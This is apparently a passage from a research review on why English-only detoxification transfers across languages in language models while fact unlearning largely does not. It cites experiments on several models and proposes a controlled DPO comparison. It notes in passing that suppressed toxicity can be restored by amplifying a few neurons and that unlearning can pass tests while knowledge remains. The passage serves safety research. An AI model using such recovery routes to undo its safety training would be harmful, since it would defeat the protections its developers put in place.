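If this is right, training can stop a model from giving an English answer in two ways. It can damage the shared part, which would also affect Chinese, or the English part, which would not. Penalizing only English answers does not favour damage to the shared part.

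UNLEARN transferred unevenly across languages. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed the test for forgetting in Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, but not in Hindi written in its usual script. Its general ability score also fell by 14% in Spanish and 31% in Hindi. Passing the test is weak evidence that the model has forgotten a fact, because it means only that a statistical comparison found no clear difference between two sets of outputs.

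Skow and colleagues provide broader evidence of separate routes. In their tests on 174 combinations of language and script, unlearning a fact through one route blocked fewer than 20% of the other routes as completely.

Nobody has divided toxicity into shared and language-specific parts in the same way, but the toxic neurons and features that researchers have found overlap only partly between languages. So facts and toxicity both have shared and language-specific parts, and they differ in how much is shared.

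The training data may widen the difference between detoxification and unlearning. The pairs that Li, Yong and Bach used to detoxify mGPT covered many subjects, so the model could probably fit them most easily by becoming less abusive in general. Xiang and colleagues removed facts about only two authors, and a model can fit that training data by changing how it responds to two names.

### Is it easier to suppress than to remove?

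Detoxification has an easier goal than unlearning, but this explains less than it seems to about why toxic behaviour changes across languages when knowledge does not. Detoxification would fail in English too if researchers judged it by whether the toxicity could be recovered, since amplifying seven neurons brought it back in GPT-2.

But unlearning often fails in other languages even when it only has to suppress answers, not remove the underlying knowledge. When Qwen2.5 had learned facts in both Chinese and English, unlearning them in English didn't suppress its answers to ordinary Chinese questions. The difference between suppression and removal therefore can't be the whole explanation.

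The distinction between behaviour and knowledge helps explain why some kinds of unlearning seem to transfer well. The Harry Potter result in Spanish, for example, may have been a change of style, which is closer to detoxification than to the loss of a fact.

### Are memorized facts harder to shift?

A toxic continuation is also usually one of many things a model might write, while the answer to a memorized question is often the only likely one. The same change to the model can therefore affect results on the two kinds of test very differently.

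Suppose English training divides the odds of an unwanted output in Korean by e², or about 7.4. A toxic continuation with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so its chance falls to 1.5%, a reduction of 85%. A memorized answer with a 99% chance has odds of 99 to 1, so its chance falls only to 93%. A researcher would report excellent transfer for toxicity and almost none for the fact, even though training divided the odds of both by the same factor.

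This is a calculation rather than a finding, but its starting conditions are realistic. Farashah and colleagues trained Aya Expanse until its average length-adjusted probability for correct answers was between 0.90 and 0.98 in every language. By contrast, mGPT's average toxicity score was about 0.12 before detoxification. Although a score is not a probability, this suggests that most of mGPT's output was not abusive.

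Confidence can't explain everything either. Qwen2.5 had learned the invented facts almost equally well in German, Turkish and Chinese, yet unlearning in English affected Chinese far less, so something about the languages must also matter.

### What happened when one model lost both facts and stereotypes?

Farashah and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They ran two experiments on Aya Expanse in the same ten languages, one on facts about invented authors and one on stereotypes. Avoiding stereotypes is a broad change in behaviour, as avoiding toxic text is, although stereotypes are not toxic text.

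Negative preference optimization (NPO) in English lowered the probability of the correct answers about the authors from 0.98 to 0.25 in English. In the other nine languages, the probability remained at about 85% of its earlier value on average. By contrast, NPO in English worked on stereotypes in all ten languages.

More intensive training doesn't explain the difference. Training on the data about stereotypes transferred better than training on the data about authors, even though it used a quarter of the learning rate and one pass through the data instead of five.

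This supports the idea that breadth matters, but the experiments differed in other ways. The stereotype questions were multiple-choice and "Unknown" was always an option, so a moderate shift in the model's preferences might change its answer. The training also rewarded the "Unknown" answer directly. The model had learned the invented facts separately in all ten languages, which tends to make them harder to remove from all of them. It also began with different levels of bias in different languages, which makes the amount of transfer hard to measure.

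Neplenbroek and colleagues also applied English detoxification to Aya Expanse, and its expected maximum toxicity fell by 40% in other languages. Farashah and colleagues used seven of those languages in their experiments. However, the methods and scores were too different to meaningfully compare the 40% drop in toxicity with the 15% drop in probability.

### How could one experiment test the explanations?

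A fair comparison would use DPO to train copies of the same model for either detoxification or unlearning, with the same number of English preference pairs for each. For detoxification, the rejected text would be abusive. For unlearning, it would be the correct answer to a question, with "I'm not sure" as the preferred reply. Training would stop when each copy had lost the same share of its unwanted behaviour in English. The researchers would then measure how much of that behaviour each copy had lost in each of the other languages.

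Aya Expanse would be a sensible choice, because it kept to the language of the prompt after English detoxification. A few variations on the experiment would separate the explanations:

| Possible reason for the difference | Variation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity is broader than a fact | Unlearn thousands of facts on one subject instead of a few about two people | Unlearning transfers much better |
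| Training changes different layers | Restrict both kinds of training to the same middle layers | The gap between them shrinks |
| The model is surer of facts than of insults | Unlearn facts that the model gets right only some of the time | Unlearning transfers about as well as detoxification |
| Suppression is easier than removal | Try to recover both the abuse and the facts afterwards | Both come back, in English as well as in other languages |

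More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, training on thousands of facts might transfer better because it changes the shared layers more, so the researchers would also have to record where each kind of training changed the model.

Harmful requests would be a useful third case to test. Refusing them is also a broad behaviour, but it depends on recognizing harm. If recognition limits transfer, English refusal training should work nearly as well as detoxification in languages such as Spanish and much less well in languages such as Yoruba.
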